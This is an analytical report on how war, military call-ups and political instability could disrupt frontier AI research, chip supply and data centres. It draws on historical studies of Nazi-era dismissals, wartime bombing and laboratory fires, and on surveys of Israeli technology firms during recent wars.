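# How war, mobilization and political instability could disrupt frontier AI research and chip sites

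## What is exposed, and where is it?

Frontier AI research aims to build the most capable general AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies do most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to universities working alone. The work requires people who know how to train such models, chips, and data centres to house and power the chips. All of these are concentrated in a few places, some of them in or near conflict zones. In 2026, attacks hit data centres in the Gulf during the war with Iran.

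How much a war, a military call-up or a political upheaval would slow AI development depends on what is in the affected area and whether anyone elsewhere can take over the work done there.

### People

Nobody publishes a headcount of the people who train frontier models, so every estimate of where they work relies on a proxy. The most common is authorship at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine-learning conferences. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reported that China had more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* attributes that figure to the research-analytics firm Digital Science. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reprints The Economist's tally of NeurIPS first authors by the country where they work. The table compares that tally with two counts from Stanford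 HAI.

| Country | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | 50 |
| China | 2,152 | not covered | 30 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5,960 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 34,370 | 1 |
| Israel | outside the top ten | 5,190 | not listed |

The columns rank countries very differently. South Korea is slightly ahead of Britain at the conference and ahead in models, though it has only about a sixth as many authors and inventors. Britain's single model also looks odd, since Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its head office in London. Google's models presumably count as American. None of the columns measures laboratory staff. The middle one counts anybody with a visible record of papers, datasets or models, a far larger group than the few thousand people at the frontier.

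The San Francisco Bay Area ranks first by most measures that involve companies. *Bay Area Bonanza*, from the corporate-location trade magazine Site Selection, sorts 500 leading AI firms by city. San Francisco has 70, and seven neighbouring cities from Palo Alto to San Jose have another 73, so the area holds more than a quarter of the list. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have head offices there, released 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Counts of papers give a different ranking. AI World's *Mapping the US AI ecosystem* (2026) put Boston first among American cities in 2025 with 704 papers and San Francisco fifth with 434. This is partly because San Francisco and San Jose are counted separately; together they have 996. Another reason is probably that the leading developers now withhold much of their work from publication.

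London is the main outpost of the American companies. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI each employed about 200 people there, and that Anthropic was taking an office with room for 800 and OpenAI one with room for more than 500. Both chose the area around King's Cross, where Google DeepMind and Meta already have offices. According to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*, the city has more AI companies with 50 or more employees than San Francisco. But it has only 19 of Site Selection's 500 firms, so it may have many mid-sized firms and few leading ones.

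An office address is weak evidence that research happens there. Anthropic (2025) listed offices in London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru, with Paris and Munich to follow. Anthropic had singled out Zurich as research-focused in an earlier announcement of its European hiring, and much of the rest of the announcement was about selling to businesses. The head-office address in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, is a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco. Job advertisements are not much better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, warns that they show the roles a company wants to fill rather than the staff it has.

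In China, how important a city appears depends even more on what one counts. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) covers every paper at NeurIPS 2025 and names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of research. Beijing has 23 of Site Selection's 500 firms. It also has Tsinghua University, which released four notable models in 2025, and the developers ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which released three each. Hangzhou has five firms on the list, the same as Miami, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both have their head offices there, released 15 notable models between them in 2025, half of China's total.

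DeepSeek also provides rare evidence of how many people a frontier effort involves. The Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on the company's seven main papers, and more than half had never worked or studied outside China.

Israel has few AI researchers in absolute terms but many for its population. Stanford HAI counts 52 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants there, slightly above Britain's 50. According to a tally reprinted by MUFG, Israel was among the top ten countries at NeurIPS in 2016 but had dropped out by 2025. Conference authorship probably understates Israel's contribution, since much of its technical work happens in research centres run by foreign companies, including Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips.

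The Gulf matters more for its data centres than for its researchers, who are few and spread over several countries. Stanford HAI counts 3,430 authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia and 3,090 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each country has fewer than Israel, but together they have slightly more than South Korea. One institution in the region stands out at NeurIPS, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which opened only recently.

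Small changes in method can reorder all of these rankings. A chart of conference papers that went viral in 2026 gave every institution named on a paper a full point, however many institutions shared the work. Its maker also compiled a separate ranking by first author alone, as South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) explained. AI World, whose team produced the NeurIPS study, changed how it identified affiliations before it analysed ICLR, another large conference, in 2026, so its two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Despite these differences, the United States and China remain far ahead of everybody else, but the order of the smaller places is much less certain.

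### Chips

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. According to Stanford HAI, the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers the three inputs to an AI accelerator, the kind of processor used for frontier AI. For leading accelerators, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes silicon wafers carrying the processors on the most advanced production lines in its fabs, or chip factories. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory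 into an accelerator.

Taiwan dominates the first and last of these steps, and South Korea dominates memory. TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, although its American expansion began operating in 2025. Of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. OpenAI also turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip.

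An accelerator needs all of its components, so the scarcest one limits output. This is why Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* argues that a count of finished chips cannot show which part of the chain is the limit. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each month fabs can supply processors for 100 accelerators, memory makers can supply enough for 80, and packaging lines can handle 60. Output is then 60. Losing a fifth of the fabs would not change that month's output, because there would still be processors for 80 accelerators, but losing a fifth of the packaging lines would cut it to 48. In reality, fabs seem to have little spare capacity. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that company leaders repeatedly named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck, and a Broadcom executive said TSMC was hitting its limits.

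### Data centres

The United States has 5,427 data centres, by Stanford HAI's count, against 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. These counts are nearly useless as a guide to AI below first place because they treat a small server hall and a giant training site alike. Estimates of computing capacity look very different. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the capacity in AI clusters and China 15%, with Germany marginal.

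China's share is the least certain of these numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a long way from any front line. The Gulf matters mostly for what its governments and their American partners plan to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists a planned 5-gigawatt site in the UAE and three gigawatt-scale sites in Saudi Arabia. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the UAE site alone would equal about a sixth of that. These sites have only been announced, and large projects are often scaled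 back or delayed. Alexander (2026) finished an optimistic first version of *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* in late February 2026 and kept its main judgement after the war began. The Carnegie Endowment also describes Gulf states as courting developers with energy and capital.

A frontier developer that lost a site could in principle rent capacity on AI chips already running in other data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It expects this fallback to shrink if the leading developers' compute keeps growing faster than the world total.

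### What exposure means

It is tempting to read these figures as a list of dangers, with the biggest cluster at the top. That would be a mistake, because the chance of trouble differs enormously between California and the Gulf. Exposure here means the share of an activity at a place, multiplied by the chance of a disruption there and by its depth:

exposure = share × chance × depth

Depth is the fraction of a place's contribution that would be lost over a given period, after allowing for repairs and for work that moves elsewhere.

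The numbers in this example are invented. City A holds 30% of the world's frontier researchers and has a 1% chance each year of a serious disruption, which would halve the city's research output for that year. Its exposure, meaning its expected annual loss, is 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.15% of the world's research. City B holds only 3% of the researchers, but it has a 20% chance each year of a serious disruption, which would reduce its output for that year by a quarter. Its exposure is 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.25, which is also 0.15%.

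A hypothetical Town C has 0.5% of the researchers, a 2% chance of disruption and a loss of 80% if it happens. Measured by researchers, its exposure is only 0.008%. But if Town C makes a part that goes into 90% of the world's AI chips, and nobody else can make it, the relevant share for chip output is 90%, and the exposure of that output is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.44%. A place with few researchers can therefore matter more than a famous cluster, because exposure depends on the share of the activity that would stop without it. The same applies to skills. Stanford HAI describes decades of accumulated expertise, along with special equipment and heavy investment, as the barrier to entry at every layer of the chip supply chain, and a rival cannot acquire such expertise quickly.

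The formula gives only an average, which hides how severe a loss could be. Town C's 1.44% is the average of losing nothing in 49 years out of 50 and losing 72% of chip output in the other. Two places with equal exposure can therefore call for very different preparations. The chance and the depth are also judgements, and informed people differ widely on both for events without precedent, such as a war over Taiwan. Some estimates cover only part of the formula. Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain, but this figure measures the effect of a shock, not its likelihood.

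### How conflict reaches research

Conflict can reach a research site through four channels:

- **Loss of people.** Researchers die, emigrate, lose their posts or go into uniform under mobilization, the state's calling up of reservists or conscripts; a sudden loss of this sort is a human-capital shock.
- **Damage to sites.** Bombing, fire or sabotage destroys buildings, equipment or stored material, which is a physical-capital shock.
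- **Broken contact.** Visa bans, sanctions, closed airspace or plain suspicion cut researchers off from colleagues abroad.
- **Cut supplies.** Blockades and export bans keep chips, parts or fuel from sites that are themselves unharmed.

The last two act from a distance and matter most for the Bay Area, because its chips come largely from Taiwan and many of its researchers come from China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of those who worked at American institutions, 27% had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States.

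Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, despite years of visa trouble, travel bans and espionage cases. Only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. This is reassuring, but these researchers had already settled in the US, and the pressure on them fell well short of war. The sample also covers only one conference's authors from 2019, and there are signs that fewer young Chinese researchers now come to the US. The ten who left were not a random group. They included Yang Zhilin, who returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which has since built some of the strongest open models in the world.

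## Does losing researchers or losing laboratories do more lasting harm to research?

Between 1933 and 1945, German and Austrian universities lost many of their scientists and then many of their buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that this decline persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output then recovered.

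Losing laboratories can also do lasting harm. Later work on laboratory fires found such harm from the loss of certain kinds of equipment, and AI depends on machines far more than a university chemistry department did in 1940.

### The dismissals and the bombing

Good departments attract good scientists, who attract money for equipment, so comparing strong and weak departments does not easily show whether the scientists or the equipment produce the high output. Waldinger needed losses that affected departments for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it happens to some groups and not others, much as a treatment does in a planned trial.

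*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), an earlier draft of the paper, describes the dismissals in detail. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included university staff. It extended the law to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. By 1940 the universities had dismissed 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians. Losses varied widely, even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists.

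The bombing was also uneven, but which departments burned was largely a matter of luck. Allied directives never listed universities as targets, and bombers could not aim precisely enough to hit a particular building. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and a raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart that October also hit 25 other cities. Most of the damage came in 1944 and 1945, when fires destroyed equipment and manuscripts along with the buildings.

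Waldinger listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at 35 universities, 105 departments in all, at seven dates from 1926 to 1980. For each scientist he counted papers in top journals over the five years around each date, and he added these up by department. He also ran the analysis with each paper weighted by its later citations, which gave similar results. University archives supplied the figures for bomb damage. In simplified form, he then estimated this equation:

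output(d, t) = a(d) + b(t) + h(t) × dismissed(d) + p(t) × destroyed(d) + error

Here d is a department and t is a year. The term a(d) is a constant for each department, so the estimate compares each department with its own past. The term b(t) accounts for anything that affected all departments in a given year. The term h(t) is the change in output for each scientist a department had lost, and p(t) is the change for each percentage point of its buildings destroyed. Both have a separate value for every year, so they show whether the effect of a loss fades. The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so losing 10% of them meant losing about one person.

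A standard deviation here is roughly the typical gap between a department's output and the average for its subject. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 to about the 48th. Both falls are modest, but the effect of the dismissals was still there in 1980, almost half a century later.

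Waldinger estimated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by 9,576 top-journal papers between 1933 and 1980, or a third. The dismissed scientists themselves had written only 1,181. Bombing reduced the damaged departments' output by 1,028 papers, or 5.7%.

Most of the loss, then, was work that other people would have done in those departments. This was partly because the departments shrank, but Waldinger found that a lasting fall in the quality of new hires also mattered a great deal. Star scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that has lost its stars finds it harder to recruit. Losing somebody in the top 5% by citations lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, several times the effect of losing an average colleague. The Nazis dismissed many stars, including eleven past or future Nobel laureates. The 15% of physicists who lost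 their posts had received 64% of the citations to their field's earlier papers.

The estimate for bombing is shakier than the estimate for dismissals. A university could move a bombed-out department into another department's rooms, which spread the damage around, and the archives contained errors. Waldinger tried to allow for both problems, and the effect of losing 10% of buildings, in standard deviations, grew:

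| How destruction was measured | 1950 | 1961 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own buildings | −0.05 | no significant difference | slightly above undamaged departments |
| All the university's science buildings | −0.11 | still lower | recovered |
| Own buildings, corrected for measurement error | −0.13 | −0.11 | recovered |

In the least favourable version of the estimates, bombing did more than half as much harm in 1950 as dismissals did, and its effect lasted well into the 1960s. The effect eventually disappeared in every version, but one that a historian of science would call temporary could still last long enough to matter for an AI timeline. The 1950 figure covers papers from about 1947 to 1951, so the study does not cover the first two years after the war, when the damage was presumably worst.

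The study also measures the loss to departments, which was larger than the loss to science as a whole. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, some of them from Göttingen to Princeton, and the majority found university posts abroad, chiefly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland.

### Equipment that nobody sells

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about the loss of laboratories. They collected about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and similar events at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any that hurt or killed people. They then matched 244 affected laboratory heads with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers afterward, or 18% fewer when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery twenty years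 later.

General upheaval does not seem to explain this, because scientists in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage were virtually unaffected, as were those whose losses were under $100,000.

How long the harm lasted depended on the kind of equipment lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler distinguish generic capital, which a laboratory can buy from a vendor, from specialized capital, which scientists make themselves for a particular line of research. Losing generic capital reduced output for two years at most, and some scientists in very old laboratories who lost only generic capital became more productive, presumably because the replacements were better. Losing specialized capital did lasting damage. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed equipment and material worth about $4 million, but one of the scientists affected thought the worst loss was a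 set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

This can be reconciled with Waldinger's result because he followed departments, which can renovate and hire new people, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A department can recover even if some of its members never do. The fires also make it hard to separate the loss of equipment from the loss of people's work. A strain that took 14 years to breed is a physical object, but most of its value comes from the time a scientist spent on it.

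### The Weizmann Institute

The Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, is a recent example of a research centre losing laboratories. Two Iranian ballistic missiles struck its campus in the early hours of 15 June 2025. According to the institute's *Rebuilding life out of loss* (2025), one hit a life-sciences building directly, and the blast wrecked a neighbouring biology building. Environmental-science laboratories also suffered catastrophic damage. The other missile hit a chemistry building that was nearly finished. Nobody died, although rescuers had to bring out a doctoral student who had been working overnight. The strike halted work in 52 laboratories, almost a fifth of the institute's research.

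The losses from the Iranian missile strike on the Weizmann Institute were therefore almost entirely physical, unlike those from the war in Ukraine, where universities have lost both staff and buildings. The institute estimated that rebuilding would cost about $500 million. Calcalist's *Weizmann Institute appeals for public support after devastating Iranian missile strike* reported physical damage of 2 billion shekels, then about $570 million, and said that a single laboratory building costs about $50 million without equipment and up to $100 million with it. The institute was raising money when it gave these figures, but they are plausible for the damage described.

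Most of the Weizmann Institute's damaged buildings were repaired quickly. Calcalist's *Weizmann Institute rebuilds after Iranian missile strike* reported that nine months after the attack 72 of the 77 damaged buildings were back in order, and that repairs to another five would take up to two years. This count somewhat overstates the recovery, because a building with broken windows counts the same as a gutted one, and the life-sciences building that was hit directly was still only partly rebuilt. IsraelValley's *L'Institut Weizmann des Sciences* (2026), a short news item from late October, still described major reconstruction work.

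A laboratory can also reopen without recovering the research it lost. PressTV's *‘Stronger than before’* (2026) claimed that a laser and plasma institute in Tehran had resumed work within days of a US-Israeli attack on 3 April 2026. PressTV is a state broadcaster with a strong incentive to report a quick recovery. Even if the claim is true, the institute could still have lost years of results.

Most of the permanent losses at Weizmann were things that existed in only one copy. Tamar Geiger, who studies the proteins in tumours, lost all her clinical samples and a mass spectrometer that her laboratory had upgraded only weeks earlier. The machine can be bought again, and doctors can resend most of the samples, but six cannot be replaced, including one from a child with a rare brain tumour. Sarel Fleishman, a biochemist at the institute, told Calcalist that some laboratories had lost all their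 materials, whose value lay in years of expertise and effort.

What survived the strike depended a good deal on luck. Ella Herzog, a doctoral student, was midway through a preclinical trial of antibodies she had spent five years developing. The strike ended the trial, but most of the antibodies turned out to be intact after she and her colleagues carried freezer shelves out of the building by hand. The ecologist Dan Yakir lost his laboratory, but his mobile laboratory survived because it happened to be parked elsewhere that night.

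"We lost our equipment, but not our knowledge or our people," said Yoseph Addadi, who runs the institute's cancer-imaging unit. Waldinger's results suggest that he has good reason to be optimistic about the institute as a whole, but Baruffaldi and Gaessler's results suggest that some of his colleagues will never fully catch up. It is too early to check either prediction against publications.

### Cut off from the frontier

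Research can also suffer when scientists and their laboratories are unharmed. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers, led by Germany, lost contact with each other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure the disruption. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard after publication before the war, and about 500 days in 1917. International congresses almost stopped, and the Allies then boycotted German and Austrian scientists until 1926.

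After 1914 the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before, so it seems they did not know about the newer work, rather than refusing to cite their enemies.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on research by comparing fields that had depended on the other side's work with fields that had not. Before the war, American biochemists took 32% of their references to frontier research from the enemy camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates, based on 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930, imply that biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as biologists'. For Italian physicists, who depended heavily on German work, the implied fall was 55%. In the most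 dependent fields, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, which might explain the results. Iaria and colleagues used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether scientists in the dependent fields had died in greater numbers, and found that they had not. The results also held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. The most persuasive evidence is that a similar pattern appears within the United States, where there was no fighting.

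Scientists whose productivity was above the median for their field lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below it, partly because they had more papers to lose. Losing access to the top 1% of foreign research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%.

Cutting off access to journals would be much harder today. But the leading AI developers publish less than they used to, and much of their knowledge therefore spreads when people change jobs. Visa bans and severed contacts would stop that movement even if the internet stayed open.

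### How far this carries over to AI

The image-analysis team in Addadi's unit is probably the part of the Weizmann Institute most like an AI laboratory. It works on computers, a few of which survived, and it was running again within days. The microscopists in the same unit were still waiting for new instruments in November. An AI developer that keeps copies of its code, trained models and results in several countries could lose a building without losing the work. But developers have a reason to limit copies of their best models, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

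AI chips mostly count as generic capital in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's sense, because vendors sell them. The equipment in the Gulf data centres that attacks hit in 2026 was largely generic. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the capacity lost with a site that held 5% of the total would equal only about 1.5% of the total a year later. On this reasoning, the harm from losing a data centre should fade much faster than the harm from losing a university building did in 1945.

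That holds only while somebody is making the replacements. Laboratory mice were a generic product until 1989, when a fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder, killed about 400,000 of them and left biomedical researchers across North America short. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) found that the research of scientists who had depended on the missing strains suffered even though their own laboratories were unharmed, and that the effect was strongest among those with no substitute. AI chips come from even fewer places, and a fab is more like the Santa Cruz strains than like a data centre, because engineers spend years tuning it and nobody can order a finished one.

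Waldinger's percentages are also hard to apply to AI. He compared losing 10% of the scientists with losing 10% of the buildings, and neither was worth a huge sum in a 1930s university department. A large AI data centre costs billions of dollars, and a model's capability depends heavily on compute. Waldinger found that bombing hurt chemists' research no more than that of mathematicians, who need hardly any equipment. The estimates for single subjects may have been too imprecise to show a difference. Or perhaps none of the fields he studied relied on equipment the way AI does, in which case his 0.05 would understate the harm to a frontier developer that lost its facilities.

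Waldinger's result for losing researchers probably applies to frontier AI better than his result for losing laboratories, at least when the losses are permanent. Frontier AI research is a small field in which stars matter greatly and attract others, so a city that drove its best researchers away could expect to keep losing people. The world might lose much less, since researchers who leave go on working, as Yang Zhilin did at Moonshot AI. Mobilization differs because most reservists return to their jobs within months, whereas the scientists whom the Nazis dismissed did not get their posts back while the regime lasted. Waldinger's data give no reason to think that a department would suffer for decades because a tenth of its staff had been away for a season.

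For AI timelines, the size of the initial loss may matter more than the lasting harm that made Waldinger's study famous. Worse hiring takes years to affect results, while losing compute would slow a developer at once. A developer that expects to build far more capable systems within two or three years might prefer losing a few good researchers to losing half its chips, even if the researchers would be harder to replace in the long run.

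## What has war done to multinational research centres in Israel?

Israel provides the best evidence on how temporary losses of staff, such as through military call-ups, affect research. Hundreds of foreign technology companies do research and development there, and industry bodies have surveyed them and Israeli companies several times since war began in October 2023. IATI (2025), an umbrella organization for technology companies in Israel, counted about 430 multinationals in the country, with about 90,000 employees.

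Most multinational research centres in Israel came through the war fairly well. Call-ups and school closures badly disrupted their work for weeks at a time, but more centres increased hiring than cut it. Research work has also been gradually moving out of Israel, though it is unclear how much of this the war caused.

### Intel under missile attack

In 1974 the American chipmaker Intel opened its first design centre outside the United States, in Haifa, and in 1985 it opened a fab in Jerusalem. Dov Frohman, an engineer who had invented one of Intel's most important early memory chips, persuaded the company to build both. He was running Intel Israel in January 1991, when the country was expecting missile attacks from Iraq, possibly with chemical warheads. The civil defence authority told all non-essential businesses to close, and they closed one after another.

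Frohman kept Intel Israel open. According to strategy+business' *Dov Frohman Leads the Hard Way*, he thought closing the country's largest high-tech company would set a terrible precedent for smaller ones. He had also promised that it would be the last Intel operation to close in a crisis. His managers told him people would come to work if they could bring their children, so the company turned its bomb shelters into day-care centres. Nearly 80% of the staff came in, and Intel Israel missed no shipments because of the war.

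Most of this story comes from Frohman. O'Reilly's *Leadership Under Fire* is the opening of a chapter of Frohman's book *Leadership the Hard Way*, in which he presents the decision as his "moment of truth" as a leader. Maxine Fassberg, a colleague who later ran Intel Israel, confirmed the day-care centres and said that he had coerced nobody. The attendance figure, the perfect delivery record and his reasons for staying open seem to come only from him. These claims are believable, but a fab can fill orders from stock for a while, so punctual deliveries do not prove that production never slowed.

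It is also unclear how much 1991 contributed to Intel's later investment in Israel. By 1993 the Jerusalem fab was becoming obsolete, and Intel had chosen Arizona for its next plant. Frohman's engineers then found a way to modernize the old fab without stopping production, and Intel agreed. It later built two more fabs in the southern town of Kiryat Gat. A reputation for delivering in wartime probably helped, but the upgrade cost only $10 million, against about $1 billion for a new fab, so Intel might well have approved it anyway.

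The Gulf War lasted about six weeks, and Israel did not join the fighting. Intel's employees therefore faced missiles without a mass call-up, and the company knew roughly where its staff were. In a 2008 Globes interview, *From Herzl of high tech to prophet of doom*, Frohman warned that having coped in the past did not mean Israel would always succeed.

### The call-up of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army mobilized more than 350,000 reservists. Calcalist's *Over 70% of Israeli high-tech companies report difficulties* put the average loss at about 10% of a company's employees over the first two weeks. Ynet gave 10% to 15% for most large companies, and The Australian Jewish News' *70 per cent of tech firms face operating difficulties* gave 15% to 20% for the whole sector. All three figures look like rough estimates rather than payroll counts.

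The Israel Innovation Authority (2023), the public body that funds and promotes the country's technology industry, surveyed about 500 companies that month with SNPI, a policy institute. Seventy percent said the call-up had disrupted their operations. The share across the whole industry was probably lower, because every high-tech company was invited to take part and, as the authority warned, those in greater distress had more reason to reply. The industry was already weak before the war, after a worldwide slump in investment and months of political crisis at home.

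Among multinationals, 80% reported trouble with staff, which was above the average for all companies, but only 54% reported trouble with projects and orders, compared with 75% of locally owned companies. The authority attributes this to their parent companies having business elsewhere. Most high-tech companies also had branches abroad that could take over some of the work, according to Calcalist. The call-up caused only part of the staffing problem. Many employees who were not called up had children at home or were too worried to concentrate.

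Three months later, the accounting firm EY asked 60 managers at multinationals in Israel how the war had affected business. Sixty percent said the impact was minimal, 30% said it was limited and 10% said it was severe (Wrobel, 2024, *Majority of multinational companies operating in Israel see limited impact from war*). This is compatible with the 80% in October, because a company can struggle to staff its projects without losing much business, and some reservists were already returning to work by January.

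Smaller companies had a harder time as the war went on. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025) wrote to more than 8,800 high-tech companies in November 2024 and received 664 replies, mostly from founders. Of these, 62% largely agreed that the security situation had made them miss development or sales targets, and 20% had moved some activity or staff abroad. Most of the harm from reserve duty came from the absence of founders and people in critical roles. Losing 10% of its staff may barely affect a company or may halt its work, depending on who they are.

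### Two surveys that seem to disagree

IATI and EY surveyed the heads of more than 60 multinationals' Israeli operations in late 2025. The next spring, the Israel Innovation Authority surveyed 637 executives for its *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026). The two surveys' results seem very different.

| | Multinationals, late 2025 | High-tech companies, 18–23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Heads of Israeli operations | Founders and executives, mostly of start-ups and growing companies |
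| State of the war | Two years after October 2023 | Third week of the war with Iran |
| Effect on work | 57% no change in activity, 22% less, 21% more | 87% behind on development targets or launches, 42% significantly |
| Effect on staff | 41% hired more, 20% hired less | 48% had more than a quarter of staff absent |
| Leaving Israel | 53% had more employees asking to relocate | 31% were considering moving activity abroad |

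Start-ups are much more fragile than multinationals. In the November 2024 survey, about half of the companies expected to run out of money within about six months unless they raised more. A delayed investment can therefore threaten a start-up more than a missile strike, and in March 2026, 71% of companies said the war had affected their fundraising. The Israeli centre of a company such as Microsoft does not have to find investors, and its parent company can keep funding it through a bad quarter.

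The March survey also took place at about the worst time, when the absent staff included reservists, parents whose children had no school or nursery, and people kept home by security restrictions. IATI, by contrast, asked multinationals about the previous two years, which was long enough for most of them to catch up. A centre could lose a quarter of its staff for a month, ship a product six weeks late and truthfully report two years later that its activity had not changed.

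IATI's survey missed the multinationals that fared worst, because closed centres could not respond. IATI named eBay, ZipRecruiter and Vimeo among companies that had closed or shrunk Israeli research centres, with hundreds of layoffs. It thought that uncertainty and cancelled visits by senior managers had probably contributed to the closures, but it did not attribute them to the war alone.

A few missing companies could change the result noticeably. IATI's percentages are consistent with 51 answers, the number it gives for one of its questions, which would mean 11 companies had lost activity and 11 had gained it. If another five centres had closed and IATI had counted them as declines, the share losing activity would have been 29% (16 of 56) instead of 22%. The five closures are hypothetical, since nobody has published the real number.

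The March survey, by contrast, probably overstates the harm. The Innovation Authority had warned in 2023 that companies in distress were more likely to reply, and the same was presumably true in 2026. The heads of multinational centres, meanwhile, have some reason to sound confident, because they compete for work and money with their own companies' centres in other countries. IATI's respondents ranked this competition as their second-biggest challenge, after security. The typical multinational centre was therefore probably somewhat worse off than IATI's figures suggest, and the typical Israeli start-up somewhat better off than the March figures suggest.

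A minority of multinationals lost activity, and for most of them the loss looks lasting. Of the roughly 11 affected, about seven expected to stay at their lower level after the war, two expected to shrink further, one expected to return to its old level and one expected to grow beyond it.

The figures on leaving Israel are easy to overstate. IATI's 53% is the share of companies where relocation requests had increased, not the share of employees who wanted to go. Elsewhere in the industry, Calcalist's *The great high-tech shift* (2026) reports that 35% of companies saw more requests at the end of 2025, but only 19% sent more people abroad. Employees of multinationals may ask more often because their employers have offices abroad to send them to. A company that tells a survey in the third week of a war that it is considering a move may also later drop the idea, although the Innovation Authority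 found that the hardest-hit companies were the most likely to consider moving.

### Fewer research jobs

The number of research and development employees in Israeli high-tech fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first fall in a decade. Their share of the sector's jobs also fell, from 51% to 49%, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength with Increase in GDP, Fundraising, Exits* (2026). A separate analysis by the Aaron Institute, an economic research centre at Reichman University, found a fall of 1.1%, as reported in Calcalist's *Israeli high-tech booms, but R&D jobs decline for the first time*. The authority's figures imply a fall of about 1.8%, presumably because it counts about 400,000 high-tech workers and the institute counts 570,000.

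Either way, the fall is small, and it came in a year when high-tech output grew by 8.2% and total employment in the sector grew by 2.5%. If the war were driving research out of Israel at a significant rate, these figures would probably be worse after more than two years.

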